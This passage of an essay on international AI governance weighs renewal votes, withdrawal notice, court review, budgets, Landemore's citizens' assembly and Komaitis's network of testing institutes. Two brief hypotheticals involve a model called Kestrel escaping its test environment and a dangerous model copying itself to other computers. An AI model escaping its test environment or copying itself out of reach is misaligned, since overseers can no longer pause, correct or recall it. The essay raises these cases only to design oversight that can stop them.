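An AI inspectorate that caught an American or Chinese developer breaking the rules could be shut down if one country could block its renewal. Deciding renewal by a two-thirds vote of all members would be safer. Alternatively, the rules could expire while the institution continued. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot for two-year terms, select three constitutions for AI models. Developers would have to adopt one to win federal contracts. After two years, a new council could keep, amend or replace the three, so removing a bad rule wouldn't require closing the council.

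States can also restrain a body by leaving it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, which is too short to stop a country from preparing a violation and then withdrawing. The International Criminal Court requires a year's notice, and a country that leaves remains answerable for what happened while it was a member. The Philippines left in March 2019, but in March 2025 Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to the court over killings that took place while the country was a member. An AI treaty could likewise keep inspectors in place for a year after notice and require the departing state to preserve its records.

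The right to leave protects strong countries much more than weak ones. The United States could leave an AI body and lose little, while a small country might lose access to chips and models.

### Courts, published reasons and money

In 2001 the Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman it suspected of funding al-Qaeda. He could not see the evidence or contest it. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the rules that applied the freeze to him. The Council created an ombudsperson the next year to review such cases, and it removed Kadi from its sanctions list in 2012. The case shows that a court can restrain even the Security Council indirectly, by ruling on the laws that carry out its orders. But Kadi's removal took 11 years, and an AI developer that had to wait that long for relief could go out of business.

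An AI body would need its own court, with judges cleared to see dangerous test results and required to rule within days. Even a fast court could address only part of the complaint because, as Grant and Keohane note, courts judge whether officials obeyed the law. The court could decide whether the body had the right to set a pass mark for Kestrel, but probably not whether that mark was sensible.

The treaty would also have to specify who may sue the AI body. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, about 10,000 people died, and American courts dismissed the victims' case because the UN has legal immunity. If the AI body leaked a dangerous model, it could avoid liability in court the same way unless its members had waived its immunity in advance.

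If an international AI body published the reasons for its decisions, it would help people who never go to court. The European Medicines Agency publishes its assessment of every new drug it approves or rejects, so doctors and rival companies can check the reasoning. An AI body could publish the test, the result, the pass mark and any dissent among its experts. Grant and Keohane warn that openness achieves little without a standard to judge the body against and someone able to impose a penalty. Officials can also decide first and find reasons afterwards, and a full explanation could help an attacker. To limit that risk, the body could give member governments and the court the full explanation at once, publish a summary, and release the rest after a fixed period.

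Control of the budget is the bluntest of these tools. The United States currently pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China pays 20%. If an AI body were funded in the same proportions, these two countries could withhold 42% of its income, and their companies are the ones it would mostly inspect. Withholding money might not get them what they wanted. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 2011 because UNESCO had admitted Palestine. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget, but Palestine remained a member.

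### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Except for Frazier's council and public access to courts and to the reasons for decisions, these measures mainly give power to governments. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, wants ordinary people to take part directly. On the day the AI executives addressed the Security Council, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, called for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such an assembly could help rivals slow down together.

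The argument begins with a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter chases a hare only if he expects someone else to leave. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country could gain by racing ahead.

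Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down is worth 4 to each country if both do it and 0 to a country that does it alone, while racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does. If a country believes its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, which is more than 3 only if p is above 75%. The two countries can therefore slow down without being forced, but each needs good evidence that the other will do the same.

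Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness that every side believes. The assembly would be the witness, and outside evaluators could do the verification. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds.

The argument is weakest in its assumption about how much countries value winning. If racing ahead of a rival that had slowed down were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would do better by racing even if it fully trusted the other to slow down. If Trump values the American lead that highly, a more credible witness would not change his mind. The assembly would help only governments that already want a shared slowdown but doubt that their rivals would keep to it.

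Landemore has long favoured choosing citizens by lot, and in 2023 she argued with Tang and Andrew Sorota for using this method to govern AI (*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually invite a large random group, then draw the members from those who accept so that the assembly matches the population in age, sex and education. Members hear from experts who disagree, discuss the evidence in small groups, and vote on recommendations.

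A world assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and 4 Americans. This would represent people fairly, but it would make the assembly awkward as a witness, because the US government would have to trust a group that was 96% foreign. Members from China would also return home to a government that punishes dissent, so their independence would be hard to guarantee.

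As for power, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a plan in August for a global constitution for AI. It has three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. The answers produce a draft within months.
2. People from around the world discuss and revise the draft online in real time, with AI systems running the meetings.
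3. Local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, pass their results to a global assembly, which can approve, change or replace the draft. The UN would convene it.

The result would have the standing of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. An assembly with the same standing could recommend a pace for frontier AI development, but governments and companies would still decide whether to follow it. Landemore expects that states that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. Losing those chip supplies would do little to deter the United States, which largely controls them.

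She and the philosopher John Tasioulas have also suggested a stronger role for a worldwide assembly, which could replace OpenAI's appointed board members or sit alongside them, according to Democracy Without Borders. This would give the assembly real authority, but only over one company.

At least in its first stage, the August plan depends heavily on the companies that the assembly is meant to check. Landemore acknowledges the problem, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with survey answers from 88 countries. It found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. If such models summarised the world's opinions, they could distort the draft before any human group saw it. The later stages are supposed to correct such distortions, but they are slower and more expensive.

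### What earlier assemblies achieved

Citizens' assemblies have worked on difficult subjects, with mixed results. The figures for the last two exercises in the table come from Landemore.

| Exercise | Who took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2016–18 | 99 citizens | 64% of members backed abortion without restriction as to reason; 66.4% of voters then removed the constitutional ban |
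| France, 2019–20 | 150 citizens | 149 climate proposals, which the government and parliament adopted, weakened or rejected one by one |
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 people from around the world | A declaration for the UN climate summit in Glasgow, which no government had to answer |
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Advice to the company |
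| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A test model whose answers were less biased in some areas than the standard model's |

Ireland is the best evidence that a small group can anticipate a considered public vote, but such groups don't always do so. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes that had grown out of a later assembly, with 67.7% and 73.9% voting against. The government had altered the assembly's wording, which may partly explain the defeats.

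Assessments of the French assembly's results differ. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, puts the share of proposals implemented at over 60%. But when the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10. Even President Macron's public promise to pass their proposals on "without filter" did not secure the result they wanted.

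The global exercises show that people from many countries can deliberate together. An assembly on the pace of AI would also need great powers to accept answers they disliked, and none of the exercises tested whether they would.

Some critics object to the method itself. A reviewer in The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* writes that Landemore's wider programme, which would replace elected politicians, amounts to "wringing the democracy out" of democracy. The complaint has some force here too, because nobody can vote out members chosen by lot, and members who serve once have no career to lose. But a company would find it harder to win over 100 strangers who soon return home than a regulator who may later want a job. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should pay more attention to lasting publics than to temporary groups.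 A lasting movement can punish a government that ignores it, whereas an assembly usually disbands before the government replies.

An assembly could still have a modest role in the UN's existing work. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in 2026, wants to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. In July it sent recommendations for the next session of the Global Dialogue. The recommendations are more likely to succeed because governments could accept them without giving up any power, but for the same reason they are less likely to restrain anyone.

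### Komaitis's network of separate bodies

Komaitis would avoid creating one powerful body. His example is the internet, which several organizations help coordinate but none runs. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the technical standards that let networks communicate. Regional registries distribute the numerical addresses that devices use, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the system of names and addresses.

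Security developed in a similar way. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was chaotic. Governments, companies and universities then set up their own incident teams, and in 1990 a forum began to connect them. Komaitis wants AI governance to grow like this, with the work divided roughly as follows:

- National and regional institutes test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims.
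- Governments make the rules and hold companies to them.
- Companies provide access and technical information.
- Independent researchers run their own tests, and civil society groups report effects on people's rights and lives.

Common standards would make a test in London comparable with one in Nairobi, and accreditation would show which institutes could safely handle a frontier model. California has started doing something similar. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law in September that sets standards for organisations that check AI systems and another that creates a registry of evaluators. The institutes in a network would need government funding to avoid the conflict of interest that evaluators have when they are hired by the companies they test.

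The strongest argument for the network is that several institutes can look for the same danger. If each of three institutes had a 70% chance of spotting it and they worked independently, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one did. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes a related argument about the benefits of parallel work. But false alarms also add up. If each institute wrongly raised the alarm 10% of the time, at least one of the three would do so about 27% of the time, and somebody would have to decide whom to believe.

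A network is also harder to capture or destroy than a single body. In 2021 a court in Mauritius froze the bank accounts of AFRINIC, the internet registry for Africa, during a dispute with a company over IP addresses. By 2023 AFRINIC had no working board or chief executive and was under a court-appointed receiver. The other four registries continued as usual. The case also shows a risk of court review, since one well-funded litigant helped to paralyse a body that much of Africa relied on.

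The network could not stop a dangerous training run by itself. If institutes in London and Singapore found that Kestrel was escaping its test environment, they could warn each other and alert the government of the country hosting the data centre, but only that government could order the developer to stop. If it refused, other governments could publicise the danger or restrict trade. An institute might also never get access to a model that the developer used only internally.

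Internet institutions have been reluctant to act as enforcers. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. That restraint suits a body that coordinates domain names, but an AI regulator may sometimes have to shut down an AI system.

A single international inspectorate would also need the local government to shut down a data centre, so its advantage over the network is smaller than it looks. But it could formally rule that a country had broken a treaty, which would give other states a clearer reason to act than the expert opinions the network could offer.

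Grant and Keohane are more critical of networks than Komaitis is. They found accountability weaker in informal networks of government officials than in treaty bodies, because it is often unclear who gave the networks power, the public is rarely involved, and members may collude against outsiders. They thought members with different interests could restrain one another, so a network would need institutes from countries that do not always agree, including China. Power in AI is also much more concentrated than it was on the early internet, as Komaitis acknowledges. He wants to build independent expertise partly because so few companies control the computers and the models.

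### Restraint against speed

Checks that prevent a body from acting badly can also prevent it from acting in time. Suppose a body needs several reviewers, deciding independently, to approve an order to stop a training run. In this invented example, each reviewer has a 90% chance of approving a justified order in time and a 30% chance of approving an unjustified one.

| Reviewers who must all agree | Justified orders that go ahead in time | Unjustified orders that go ahead |
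|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% |

Five reviewers would almost eliminate abuse, but the body would fail to act in time in about four real emergencies out of ten.

Grant and Keohane distinguish checks and balances, which require somebody's consent before an official acts, from accountability, in which others judge the action afterwards and impose a penalty. Only checks and balances have to delay an emergency order, so the distinction partly resolves the conflict between acting quickly and answering to the public. A body could have the power to pause a run immediately for 72 hours, but need a court hearing and a vote of member states to extend the pause.

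This works best when a mistake is easy to reverse. A short pause is fairly easy to reverse because the developer can save the model's state and resume later. If Kestrel's training used 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a needless 72-hour pause would waste about $14 million of computing. A company of that size could survive the loss, and the body could repay it. But a dangerous model that had copied itself to other computers might be impossible to recall.

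The Chemical Weapons Convention favours speed in this way. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No single country can block an inspection, but the council can still reject a clearly abusive request. However, no member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because accusing another government is a serious political step. An AI body whose own staff could order a pause would avoid that problem, but it would require more trust in its staff.

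Citizens could take part in this arrangement without responding to emergencies. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident because they work slowly, lack specialist knowledge and might have to handle dangerous information. They are much better suited to deciding beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in a crisis, and to judging afterwards whether officials kept within those limits. Setting and reviewing such limits is a more realistic job for Landemore's assembly than monitoring a slowdown day by day.

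The other devices can cause delays of their own:

| Device | How it could delay an emergency stop | How to reduce the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Officials argue about whether a new danger is on the list | Allow one short pause for dangers the treaty does not name |
| End date | The danger appears during a fight over renewal | Hold the vote a year before the powers expire |
| Withdrawal | The country with the dangerous project announces that it is leaving | Keep the power to pause throughout the notice period |
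| Court review | A judge suspends the order until the hearing | Leave the order in force but hear the case within 72 hours |
| Published reasons | Staff spend days clearing an explanation for release | Publish a short notice at once and full reasons later |
| Control of the budget | The body has too few inspectors because a member has not paid | Hold a year's costs in reserve |
| Network of institutes | Institutes disagree about the evidence | Agree in advance how many warnings oblige a government to act |

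Each remedy gives the body back some of the power that the safeguard was meant to restrain. For example, a reserve fund that lets a good body survive a hostile government would also let a bad one ignore its members for a year.

Time limits on emergency powers are also easier to write than to enforce. Under a 1973 law, an American president who sends forces into hostilities must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves, with up to 30 more days to get them out safely. In 2011 Barack Obama continued air operations over Libya past the deadline by arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". An AI body could evade a 72-hour limit more easily, by ending one pause and immediately ordering another. The treaty would have to forbid a second pause on the same evidence and let the developer go straight to the court if the body tried to impose one.
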